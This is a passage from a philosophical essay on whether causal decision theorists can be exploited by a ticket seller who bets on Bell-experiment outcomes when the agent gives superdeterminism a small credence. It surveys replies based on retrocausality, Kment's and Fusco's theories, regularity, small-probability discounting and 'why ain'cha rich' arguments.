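The theorem concerns measurements that an experimenter can combine in more than one way. A well-known example for two particles arranges nine measurements in three rows and three columns. Each measurement has the result +1 or −1, and the experimenter can perform the three in any row or column together. According to quantum mechanics, the results in each row and in the first two columns multiply to +1, but those in the third column multiply to −1. No nine results fixed in advance can satisfy all of these conditions, because the product of all nine would be +1 when calculated by rows and −1 when calculated by columns.

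The ticket doesn't involve those nine measurements. It concerns six possible readings, three at each detector, and a run reveals one from each side. The only relations between them that quantum mechanics makes certain are the three agreements on equal settings. A pair of particles that both carry YYN satisfies all of these:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left detector | Yes | Yes | No |
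| Right detector | Yes | Yes | No |

The other seven lists pass the same test, so every run has a consistent table. The Kochen-Specker theorem at most prevents a superdeterminist from extending the tables to every measurement on the two particles. The agent can still give some credence to lists that cover only the six readings she bets on, and leave open how the particles behave in other experiments.

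### Letting causal beliefs follow the evidence

If she can't exclude the case, she might revise her idea of causation. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) starts from a puzzle about chance. God offers an agent two free bets on a fair coin. One pays $100 for heads and the other $50 for tails. Satan then truthfully tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. If she uses the fair coin's chances, the heads bet is worth $50 and the tails bet $25, so heads is better. If she uses the frequency Satan reports, the heads bet is worth $1 and the tails bet $49.50, so tails is better.

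Lewis held that knowledge of a chance should normally fix an agent's credence, but that an agent with reliable news of how the chance process turns out should follow the news instead. The news here suggests betting on tails. But if the agent can also decline to bet, Satan's news concerns only what happens if she bets, and Lewis's CDT is designed to suppress news of that kind. Price concludes that Lewis must contradict either his view of evidence or CDT, or accept that the mere option of declining free money should change which bet she makes. Lewis knew of such cases and excluded them from his theory, which Price describes as withdrawing from the field.

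The third possibility is less of a threat if the K's are just "heads" and "tails". In that case, an agent who is nearly sure she will bet has an unconditional credence in heads close to 0.01, and under CDT she bets on tails even when she is allowed to decline. She would switch to heads only if her credence that she will bet at all were below about 34%. But Lewis's K's specify chances, and in his version she still has to decide whether to follow the chance of one half or Satan's record.

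The puzzle also counts against chances that measure causal influence. Lewis thought that something deserves to be called chance only if knowing it would constrain one's credences. Satan's record can override the known chance of a coin, so if the single-case chances on B2 differ from a frequency that the agent knows will continue, it is hard to see why those chances should guide her.

Ned Hall proposed removing Lewis's exception by saying that when there is reliable news about the future, the chances are not what they seem. Price extends this idea to causation. He treats causal beliefs as a guide to the conditional credences that an agent needs under EDT, assessed from her standpoint as she deliberates. If her act remains evidence for an outcome from that standpoint, she should say that the outcome depends causally on it, even if the outcome lies in the past. The classic predictor case then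 involves strange causation, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. Someone who dislikes this use of "cause" may keep the ordinary one, but Price thinks she should still take one box. In more realistic cases, such as medical ones, he expects both theories to give the traditional causalist answer.

Superdeterminism seems to be like the predictor case, because the agent can't discover the list by examining her motives, and on this hypothesis the correlation holds however she picks the settings. If we follow Price, she should treat her choice as influencing the lists. For her bets, superdeterminism then counts as a form of retrocausality, so the causal probability of agreement is 1/4 and the seller cannot exploit her.

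Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, since a new label can't make an irrational act rational. Ahmed and Caulton object similarly to the claim that an act can be evidence only of its effects. If that is so, they say, it is hard to see how CDT and EDT could ever disagree, and therefore unclear why anyone would want a specifically causal formulation. A two-boxer would escape the exploit this way only by giving up two-boxing, the verdict that made CDT attractive.

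### Bets on deterministic laws

Ahmed has constructed other bets that pose the same challenge to CDT without quantum mechanics. Kment discusses two of them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In the first, the agent is certain that determinism is true and must decide whether to raise her arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that she would not raise it.

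| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She can't influence yesterday's state or the laws, so under CDT, raising her arm is better by $9 whether or not P is true. But if she raises it, P is certainly false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is certainly true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment think she clearly should keep it down.

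In the second bet, she is highly confident of a deterministic law L, must either assert or deny it, and cares only about speaking the truth. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she had acted differently, the past would have been almost exactly the same, so a small violation of the laws would have occurred. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. Had she denied it instead, L would have been false and her denial true. So under CDT, denying L is at least as good as asserting it, however confident she is of L.

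James Joyce, who defends CDT, replies that if such a law is true, the agent has no real choice, because the past and the law already rule out one of her options. She should therefore assess her options on the assumption that the law is false. Kment objects with another bet, offered to an agent who is almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1.

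The same reasoning would have odd results for the $1,200 ticket. It protects the agent if superdeterminism is the only deterministic hypothesis she entertains, because she sets it aside. But suppose she gives 99% credence to Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, and 1% to goblins who only bias her choices. She would have to ignore Bohmian mechanics and value the ticket at $400, as if she were certain of the goblins.

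Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson suggest ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would require a violation of the laws. This gives the right answer in the first bet, where winning $10 by raising her arm would require such a violation. Kment's counterexample adds a coin, tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising her arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act could lawfully win or lose, so the proposal excludes no outcomes and she still raises her arm. Yet raising it wins only on heads, 40% of the time, while keeping it down wins on tails, 60% of the time. The proposal doesn't help with the ticket either, since the readings could lawfully agree or differ on any settings she picks.

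### Following EDT when the act is predetermined

Kment's own theory starts from the principle that an agent should hold fixed whatever she is certain her decision can't affect. On this principle, she should never evaluate an act by imagining that the laws or the past were different just to make room for it. She considers only those ways the unaffected facts might be that are compatible with the act. If each K is now a complete description of the unaffected facts, his rule in the present notation is

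U(A) = Σ C(K | A is possible) · V(A & K)

where "A is possible" means that the unaffected facts don't rule A out. In the first bet on determinism, raising the arm is possible only if P is false, so it is worth −$1.

If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, A is possible only when she does it, so the weights become C(K | A), as in EDT. If she is certain that they leave every option open, the weights are C(K), as in CDT. When she is unsure, the value is a weighted average of the two.

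Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 99% reliable and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that something does, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Suppose she is unsure, and her credence that the choice is predetermined does not affect how likely she thinks each choice is or how reliable she thinks the predictor is. Taking one box is then the better choice once that credence exceeds about 0.1%.

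Critics of theories like this object that the values of an agent's options can jump suddenly. Suppose an agent becomes convinced that the past gives one of her options a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. As long as she is certain that the past does not determine her choice, the values stay at $500,000 and $501,000. They change abruptly only when she accepts that the past does determine her choice. Kment replies that the jump is not surprising, because her credences on the assumption that an act is possible change just as abruptly.

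His rule gives different answers about the $1,200 ticket for different kinds of superdeterminism. If the past fully determines the agent's settings, she follows EDT on that hypothesis, agreement has a probability of 1/4, and the ticket is worth $300. But the goblins with biased switches give each pair of settings a probability of 1/4 or 3/8, whatever list the particles carry. No list rules out any choice, so she follows CDT on that hypothesis, and the probability of agreement is again 1/3.

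The rule can even increase her loss. Suppose she gives 1% credence to these goblins and the rest to Bohmian mechanics, is sure she will buy a ticket, and thinks she is equally likely to pick each of the three pairs. When she evaluates the ticket for 1 and 2, she drops every Bohmian K on which she was going to pick another pair. This removes two thirds of the credence in Bohmian mechanics but none of the credence in the goblins, so the goblins' share rises to about 2.9%. She now values the ticket at about $302.94, compared with $301 under ordinary CDT. Kment's theory therefore protects her from a fully deterministic conspiracy, but not from one that works by changing the odds.

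### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues that causalists can't solve the problem just by finding a better way to suppose that an agent acts differently. Fusco sets out his proof in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Suppose an agent is very confident of D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. Let H be the proposition that the initial conditions of the universe, given D, lead her to raise her hand. The proof uses two decision problems. In the first, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. The second is a Newcomb problem, in which she gets a large sum if H is true, whatever she does, and a small extra sum for keeping her hand down.

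Elga thinks she should raise her hand in the first problem, and a causalist must keep it down in the second. Her credences on the supposition of each act are as follows:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros stand for combinations that the laws make impossible. Raising her hand is better in the first problem only if a is greater than d + f. Keeping it down is better in the second problem, however small the extra sum, only if a + b is no greater than d. Since none of these numbers can be negative, for both choices to be better a would have to be both greater than d and no greater than d. So if she accepts the zeros, she has to give up one of the two choices. Kment gives up two-boxing in cases like the second.

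Fusco defends CDT by denying that the agent must use the same credences in both problems when she acts. The prizes influence what she expects herself to do. As she grows more confident that she will raise her hand, she also grows more confident that the laws and initial conditions led her to do so. She can therefore start with the same credences in both problems and end with different ones, and Elga's proof doesn't apply to the final credences. If she faces both problems at once, the prizes add up, and the combined problem is a Newcomb problem only if the extra sum is larger than the prize for the bet on D.

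One of Fusco's examples is a choice between staying in Hoboken and taking a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go. An agent who starts out 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the agent becomes steadily surer of staying. Fusco would also allow the agent to go to Secaucus, because by the time she arrives she will be sure that she made the better choice. Fusco's condition for a rational act is that, as the agent becomes certain of performing it, no other option looks better.

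No option in the ticket problem meets this condition. With the goblins' figures, if the agent becomes certain that she will buy one ticket, the other two look better to her, and if she becomes certain that she will decline, at least one ticket still looks worth its price. Fusco tells the agent to satisfy the condition "if possible", but here she can't unless she can randomise among the three tickets without losing their value to her. The marble game is more like the choice between Hoboken and Secaucus. An agent who settles on one sequence of buttons becomes more confident that the marbles suit it, so Fusco's condition allows her to play and win.

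## May the agent ignore the hypothesis because it is so unlikely?

An agent whose ε is zero values the $1,200 ticket at exactly $300, so she refuses to pay $300.50 for it. An agent could protect herself from the seller this way by giving superdeterminism zero credence, or by keeping a small credence in it but leaving it out of her calculations. Many philosophers, including two of the founders of CDT, think it is irrational to give zero credence to a genuine possibility.

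### Why a possibility should get some credence

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), requires regularity of an agent's initial credences, those she has before she learns anything. He does so partly for convenience, since her credence in A given B is C(A & B) divided by C(B), which is undefined when C(B) is zero. But he also thinks regularity is a condition of being reasonable. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by some factor, so odds of zero stay at zero. Someone who starts with zero credence in a proposition and learns by this rule "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it, whatever the evidence.

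Tang reports in *Regularity Reformulated* that Skyrms made a similar point in *Causal Necessity* (1980). If an agent is certain of something that could be false, updating can never lower her credence in it, which looks dogmatic. Lewis returned to the subject in *Causal decision theory*, which contains his rule for valuing acts. Tang quotes his remark there that a failure of regularity is "tantamount to a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what".

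An agent who follows Lewis in both papers can never reduce ε to zero, because no observation contradicts a superdeterminism that reproduces the quantum statistics.

Another argument comes from betting. Credences are coherent, in the usual sense, if no set of bets that the agent considers fair would guarantee her a loss. In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a stricter condition, now called strict coherence. An agent violates it, according to the definition quoted in Ian Hacking's *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), if she would accept bets that can at best break even and might lose. According to *Strict coherence on many valued events*, Shimony and John Kemeny proved between them that strict coherence and regularity are equivalent for a finite set of propositions.

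The simplest such bet is a promise to pay $10 if a certain hypothesis is true. An agent with zero credence in the hypothesis should be willing to make this promise for nothing, although she can't gain by it and might lose. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives a less obvious example, in which the agent has a credence of one half in each of two propositions, the stronger of which implies the weaker but not the reverse. She sells a bet for £5 that pays £10 if the weaker proposition is true, and buys a bet for £5 that pays £10 if the stronger one is true. She loses £10 if only the weaker proposition is true, and otherwise breaks even.

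An agent who sets ε to zero is open to bets like these, because she is as confident that the quantum statistics hold and superdeterminism is false as she is that the quantum statistics hold. But a bookmaker could collect his winnings only by showing that superdeterminism is true, and no observation could show this for the sharp version, which has the quantum frequencies built in. So nobody can take her money for giving that version no credence, whereas a seller with a laboratory can take it if she gives the version some. Lewis's worry about stubbornness is also weaker here. An agent who rules out the sharp version from the start will never have to disregard any evidence, because none could favour that version over quantum theory.

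Both arguments are stronger for superdeterministic models that make some predictions that differ from quantum theory's, because an experiment might support one of these models. An agent who keeps an open mind about such a model can be exploited until an experiment refutes it, as long as the model predicts the right frequencies for the settings she bets on.

### Possibilities with a probability of zero

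Regularity also has well-known counterexamples. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek imagines an infinitely fine dart that lands at random on a number between 0 and 1. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Altogether, then, no more points can have a positive probability than there are whole numbers. There are far more points than that between 0 and 1, so nearly every point has a probability of zero, even though the dart could land on it.

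Lewis allowed credences to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Bernstein and Wattenberg had shown in 1969 that each point the dart might hit can be given an infinitesimal probability. Hájek points out that Lewis believed in more possible worlds than there are points on a line, and that Alexander Pruss has since proved that regularity fails whenever there are more possibilities than values a credence can take. Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race, because whenever defenders of regularity add more numbers, their opponents can add more possibilities.

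Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments against Regular Probability Measures*, rejects arguments of this kind because he thinks they rest on a misunderstanding of how numbers measure probability. He claims that a regular measure exists for any set of events, however large, if its values can be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, attributes the popularity of hyperreal credences to two mistakes.

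Some counterexamples don't involve infinity. Tang mentions an agent's credence that she exists. She might not have existed, but it seems reasonable for her to be certain that she does. Hájek's example is the possibility that there are no thinking things. A thinker may surely give this possibility zero credence.

One could avoid such cases by requiring positive credence only in what the agent doesn't *know* to be false. A physicist who knows that nobody has rigged her switches could then set ε to zero. Tang thinks most defenders of regularity would find this version too permissive. Someone may know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE without having incontrovertible evidence, so it would be rash for her to be certain. The physicist's evidence about her switches is, if anything, worse, because a superdeterministic world would look the same to her.

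### One positive credence is enough

The dart example does little to justify ignoring the hypothesis. It shows that an agent can't give positive credence, in ordinary numbers, to every possibility in a vast set. Cavalcanti lists only four general causal hypotheses, so the mathematics allows her to give each some credence. His argument also doesn't rely on regularity, as long as she has some credence in superdeterminism.

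He may need even less than that. Suppose a rational agent may set ε at either zero or 0.01. An agent who picks 0.01 makes no mistake about the evidence, but if she follows CDT, she buys the ticket for $300.50 and loses 50 cents a run on average. To defend CDT on these grounds, its defenders would have to show that *any* positive credence in superdeterminism is irrational. Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) attacks regularity as a norm of rationality, but the claim that a rational agent needn't have a positive credence is much weaker than the claim that she mustn't. The usual objections to superdeterminism justify a low credence, but it is hard to see how they could justify a credence of zero.

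A neater escape might use Lewis's infinitesimals. If ε is infinitesimal, the ticket is worth more than $300 to the agent, but by less than any fraction of a cent, so she will not pay any ordinary price above $300. She can then satisfy regularity and follow CDT without losing anything.

An infinitesimal credence is almost as hard to raise as a credence of zero. Suppose an experiment gave a result that was a billion times as probable on some superdeterministic model as on quantum theory. The agent's odds on the model would go up by a factor of a billion, but they would still be infinitesimal. The same would be true after any finite number of such experiments, so long as each multiplied the odds by a finite factor. Lewis needed infinitesimals because there are so many possible worlds, not to dismiss a hypothesis that physicists can state in a sentence.

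Hájek also argues that an agent may rationally assign no credence to a proposition, not even zero. If she assigned none to superdeterminism, Lewis's sum would be missing a term and the ticket's value under CDT would be undefined. CDT would then give her no reason to buy the ticket at $300.50 or to refuse it at $350.

### A cup of tea

The referee who compared superdeterminism to a cup of tea had a more practical objection. It is just about conceivable that drinking a cup of tea would destroy the universe, but nobody refuses tea for that reason, so the referee asked why anyone should take superdeterminism into account when she bets.

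Cavalcanti answers that people leave out such hypotheses because they judge in advance that including them wouldn't change the decision. Suppose the universe is worth as much to someone as 10¹⁵ cups of tea. If her credence in the disaster is 10⁻²⁰, the expected loss is a hundred-thousandth of a cup, and she can ignore it. If her credence were 10⁻¹⁰, the expected loss would be 100,000 cups, and Cavalcanti agrees that drinking the tea would be irrational.

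*Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that human beings don't make this advance judgement, and that making it would be "horribly uncomputable". That seems right about people, who can't consider every conceivable disaster. But the agent with the ticket doesn't have to, because she already has the hypothesis in mind. The seller has also chosen a price at which the hypothesis determines her choice. So whatever excuses her from thinking about the tea can't be a judgement that the hypothesis makes no difference.

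Cavalcanti also says that the tea hypothesis is cancelled by an equally unlikely opposite, that *not* drinking this cup will destroy the universe. The same forum post objects that he assumes this symmetry without showing it, since for all anyone knows one probability is 10⁻³² and the other 10⁻¹⁰. A commenter replies that if we don't know which is which, our credences in the two should be equal anyway. The commenter has a point, because cancellation depends on the agent's credences and not on any hidden true probabilities. But with the universe valued at 10¹⁵ cups of tea, a difference of only 10⁻¹⁴ between the two credences is worth ten cups, so even a very slight reason to think one disaster more likely than the other would decide whether to drink the tea.

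Cavalcanti doesn't consider an opposite of superdeterminism, but we can construct one for Mermin's device. Suppose that each pair of particles favours one of the three pairs of different settings, each equally often. The goblins bias the switches so that, when the settings differ, the experimenter picks the favoured pair half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. They also send a faster-than-light signal between the detectors, which makes the readings agree every time on equal settings, half the time on the favoured pair and never on the other two. The readings on different settings then agree in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of runs, as they should. But the agent's choice has no effect on which pair the particles favour, so under CDT she gives her chosen different settings a one-in-three chance of being the favoured pair. The causal probability of agreement is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

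Let δ be her credence in this story. It lowers the value of the $1,200 ticket by 100δ. If her superdeterminist credence is in ordinary goblins, who raise it by 100ε, the ticket is worth

300 + 100(ε − δ)

and the two hypotheses cancel exactly if she finds them equally likely.

She has good reason not to, because the second story gives up both local causality and statistical independence, when giving up either would be enough to explain the data. If δ is a tenth of ε, the seller still has nine tenths of his margin. If she thought the second story more likely, he could sell her a ticket that pays when the readings *differ*, which she would overvalue. She would be protected from both tickets only if she thought the two stories exactly equally likely.

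Cavalcanti's remaining replies are about how superdeterminism differs from the tea example. One is that there are more reasons to believe superdeterminism, chiefly that it keeps causes local, as he thinks relativity requires. This is fair, and it supports a larger ε for superdeterminism than for the tea, but it doesn't determine how large.

He also observes that the tea hypothesis changes the probabilities of what will happen, whereas the causal hypotheses about entangled particles don't change any evidential probabilities. This is the most important difference, and it supports the agent's case as much as his. Someone who ignores a real danger in her tea may die, but someone who ignores superdeterminism bets at the quantum odds and, by her own evidential probabilities, does better than if she had taken it seriously. She can't give this as her reason, however, if she follows CDT. With ε at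 0.01, the ticket is worth at least $301 by CDT, so refusing it at $300.50 looks to her like losing at least 50 cents. If she ignored the hypothesis because people who ignore it end up richer, she would be reasoning as one-boxers do.

### Rounding small probabilities down

She needs a reason to ignore small probabilities that doesn't depend on this bet. Bradley Monton offers one in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, starting from two puzzles. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite although most players win a few dollars. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. People who maximise expected utility will pay almost anything in such cases and will very probably end up poor. Monton concludes that we should treat very small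 probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

His target is close to what *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines as fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero and any sure benefit, some prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure benefit. The seller relied on this when he raised the prize on his 1,000-run ticket to $12,000,000 for an agent whose ε was one in a million. That ticket pays only if the readings agree in at least a third of the runs. If she rounds every probability below one in 100,000 down to zero, she treats her chance of winning as zero and won't pay $2 for the ticket. She also won't overpay for the $1,200 ticket on a single run. Unlike an agent who gives superdeterminism no credence, she can still change her mind if evidence for some version of it turns up.

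Ignoring the hypothesis works only if ε is below her threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, assumes that a sensible threshold is under 1/100, so an agent with ε at 0.01 can't ignore the hypothesis, and neither can anyone who finds superdeterminism as plausible as its defenders do. Learning can also raise an agent's credence above her threshold. If her threshold is 0.15%, and her credence in superdeterminism doubles from 0.1% to about 0.2% when experiments refute uncorrelated instruction sets, she can no longer ignore it.

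### What counts as one possibility?

Pruss has an example that shows why the rule needs more care. Someone draws a whole number at random from −1 to N and pays the player that many dollars. With N at 1,000, the average payment is $499.50 and the worst result is the loss of a dollar, so the game is plainly worth playing. But each number has a probability of 1/1,002. A player who rounds down everything under 1/1,000 will ignore every result, including all the good ones. (Pruss offers an amendment to the rule, since he is friendly to the idea behind it.)

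The same thing would happen to Lewis's formula. A dependency hypothesis is maximally specific, so in a long experiment each K describes the particles in such detail that its probability is minute, whether it belongs to superdeterminism or to Bohmian mechanics. An agent who applied the threshold to individual K's would have nothing left to average. She has to apply it to general causal hypotheses, and how she groups these will affect what she pays. Suppose her threshold is 1% and she has a credence of 0.1% in each of twenty versions of superdeterminism. If she considers each version separately, she ignores them all and the ticket is worth $300, but if she groups them together, their combined credence is 2% and the ticket is worth at least $302.

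Small risks can also add up across decisions. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 tickets and one winner. For each ticket, someone offers the agent $1 in exchange for a promise to pay $2,000 if that ticket wins. If she rounds the 0.1% risk down to zero each time, she accepts all 1,000 offers and is certain to lose $1,000, because she collects $1,000 and pays out $2,000. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes cases of this form, in which an agent ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, though she knew in advance what she would be offered.

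She can avoid the loss by applying the threshold to her whole plan instead of to each promise. This still lets her ignore superdeterminism for the Bell tickets. The raffle's risks add up to certainty because each concerns a different ticket, but the doubt about superdeterminism is the same on every run, so if her credence in it is one in a million for one ticket, it is still one in a million for 1,000 tickets.

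Ignoring small probabilities has other drawbacks. With a threshold of 0.1%, she would prefer a 0.101% chance of $1,000,000 to a 0.099% chance of any sum. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call this sort of refusal to give up a little probability for a vastly better prize "timidity". They argue that we have to choose between timidity, recklessness and a third problem, and they examine a tidied-up version of the discounting that Monton and Nicholas Smith defend.

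*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) raises a problem that matters more here. Excluding a state from an agent's calculations also affects her other choices to which the state is relevant, including bets on the state itself. Suppose her threshold is 0.1% and her credence is 0.025% that an experiment next year will find a deviation predicted by some superdeterministic model. A ticket that pays $1,000,000 if it does is worth $250 by her own credences. But she rounds the chance down to zero, so she would sell the ticket for a dollar, and the rounding that protects her from one seller lets a buyer exploit her. Her choice of what to sell has no bearing on the experiment, so without rounding she would value the ticket at $250 under either CDT or EDT.

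She might therefore restrict the rule to unlikely causal hypotheses that leave every evidential probability unchanged. She could then ignore the sharp version of superdeterminism and still bet sensibly on experiments. But the restricted rule would also apply to Fred, the smoker who thinks a gene explains the link between smoking and cancer. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth only 0.001 to him, and cancer is still worth −100. He has a credence of 0.1% that smoking itself raises his risk of cancer from 2% to 20%. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.18 × 100 = 0.018, eighteen times the pleasure, so under CDT he should stop. Under the restricted rule he would carry on smoking, because the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer is unlikely and fits the same statistics as the gene hypothesis.

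## Does a losing record show that the agent is irrational?

An agent who keeps a small credence in the unlikely hypothesis and follows CDT will go on buying the $1,200 ticket at $300.50 and lose money as a result. Whether this counts against CDT depends partly on what kind of loss it is, because philosophers call several kinds of loss "exploitation".

### Sure losses, likely losses and missed gains

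A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers acceptable but that together lose her money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Mahtani (2015) proposes in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that such bets show incoherence only if they would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved.

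The $1,200 ticket is not a Dutch book, because the readings may well agree on the run the agent has paid for, and she then makes $899.50. Her loss becomes nearly certain only over millions of runs. The ticket on a thousand runs is closer to a sure loss, since it costs her $2 practically every time, but she could still get lucky. Ahmed challenged defenders of CDT in print, offering to play the version with $2 and $1 prizes against anyone who thought the two detectors causally independent. He expected to win a dollar every four runs.

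In the marble game, Alice loses no money. She gains $1,000 but passes up an almost certain million. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, explain why a missed gain is weaker evidence against a theory than a loss. Any decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people just for using the rival. But such rewards don't make someone choose to lose money she could keep by walking away. Another person can also profit from a voluntary loss, and so has a reason to set up the problem. Newcomb's problem offers no such profit, because a two-boxer who expects the closed box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

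The line between a loss and a missed gain isn't perfectly sharp. Suppose Alice owns the right to play the repaired marble game and her ε is 0.01. If a speculator buys this right for $995,000 and plays in her place, on average he gains the $5,000 or so that she gives up.

If a bookmaker wins because he knows more than his customer, her losses don't show that she is irrational. The ticket seller has no such advantage over the agent. He doesn't know which lists the particles carry, and he doesn't need to believe that they carry any. He needs some idea of her ε to set his price, but she knows its value better than he does. Her own evidential probabilities, like his, imply that she will end up poorer.

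### Riches that were never on offer

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers. Lewis replied that when two-boxers like him chose, "there were no millions to be had". The predictor had left the closed box empty, so they could get only $1,000 or nothing, and they took the $1,000. James Joyce defends CDT in much the same way. According to the summary in Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, Joyce argues that it is misleading to compare the fortunes of people who had different options. The one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000.

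Lewis would have liked to show that both sides must accept his moral, that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that she will put the million in the closed box only if she expects the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and doesn't count it as irrational. The same happens if the choice is taking both. If EDT counts neither as irrational, the predictor never leaves the million, so EDT prefers both boxes and taking one is irrational. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. Lewis called the result a standoff, because he could consistently say that the one-boxers' riches proved nothing and they could consistently disagree.

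His argument also applies to the ticket. In a single choice, an agent who follows EDT can never expect, by her evidential probabilities, to do worse than she could have done, because EDT maximises that expectation. Calling the ticket buyer irrational because her evidential probabilities give her an expected loss therefore judges her by a standard that EDT meets automatically. A defender of CDT can fairly ask for an objection that doesn't assume EDT.

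### Money she could have kept

Lewis's reply works well for the marble game. Suppose that superdeterminism is true, in a form that limits Alice's causal expectation of F to 2, and that she declines to play. With the marbles as they were, she should have expected to score no more than about 2 and win nothing, so the million was not available to her. If superdeterminism is false, she could have won the million by playing. But an agent with ε at 0.01 who accepts $995,000 instead of playing is like someone who insured a house that never burned down. She gave up $5,000 to protect herself against the unlikely case in which she should have expected to win nothing by playing.

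The ticket buyer had $300.50 and would still have it if she had declined, so she can't say that the money was never available to her. We can therefore hold the particles fixed and ask what her other options would have brought her, which is the comparison Lewis and Joyce ask for.

The agent's purchase doesn't work as insurance, because she loses money on average even if the unlikely hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the readings agree a quarter of the time and she has paid $300.50 for something worth $300. If it is true, the goblins with biased switches exist, but on the runs where she buys the ticket for 1 and 2, those entries still match on only a quarter of the lists. If she had declined on those same runs, with those same lists, she would have been 50 cents better off on average.

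The profit she expects under CDT comes from treating the lists as a fair sample. On that assumption, the ticket gains her 1,200/3 − 300.50 = $99.50 if the goblins exist and loses her 50 cents if they don't:

0.01 × 99.50 − 0.99 × 0.50 = $0.50

But if the goblins exist, the lists on the runs where she buys are *not* a fair sample, and she knows this.

She can still say in her defence that she was right that there was a bargain and merely picked the wrong ticket. Every list matches on at least one pair of settings, so if the hypothesis is true, on every run at least one of the three tickets would have won. On the runs where she bought the ticket for 1 and 2, the entries for 1 and 3 match on three eighths of the lists, so the ticket for 1 and 3 would have been worth $450. Unfortunately, she can offer this defence whichever ticket she picks.

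The requirement to buy the ticket comes from Lewis's rule for averaging over hypotheses, not from the usual argument for taking both boxes. The principle behind that argument, as Schwarz states it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, rules out any act that the agent knows to be worse for her than another option she can identify. Taking one box violates this principle because taking both is certain to bring $1,000 more. Declining the ticket is allowed because, even if the agent were sure of the goblins, she would know only that *some* ticket beats declining, not which one. Someone can therefore accept the principle, take both boxes, and refuse the ticket.

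Even a causalist measure of success counts against her. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages a debate in which a two-boxer named Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth *creation* and not long-run wealth. A two-boxer does well by this measure, since taking the open box adds $1,000 every time. We can measure the wealth that buying a ticket creates by comparing what the agent ends up with and what she would have had if she had declined. On average, each purchase then destroys 50 cents, whether or not the goblins exist. (Chloe reaches her conclusion by way of a new causalist theory, so she needn't defend the one that recommends the ticket.)

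The agent will regret whatever she does, as a defender of CDT might point out, but she would regret declining least. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the lists are evenly mixed when she declines. Once she is certain of declining, each ticket looks worth $301, so she regrets missing a profit of 50 cents. Once she is certain of buying the ticket for 1 and 2, that ticket looks worth $300 and the others $301.50, so she expects to lose 50 cents when she could have made a dollar.

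### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer's "Adversarial Offer" produces the same kind of loss without any physics. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. The seller and the buyer both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box he buys, the evidential probability that it contains the money is 0.25. The box is therefore worth 75 cents, and buying it loses him 25 cents on average, so he would buy nothing if he followed EDT.

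Under CDT, he starts from what he thinks the seller predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she expected him to buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his credence that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 contains $3 unless she expected him to buy it, and so does box 2, so

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

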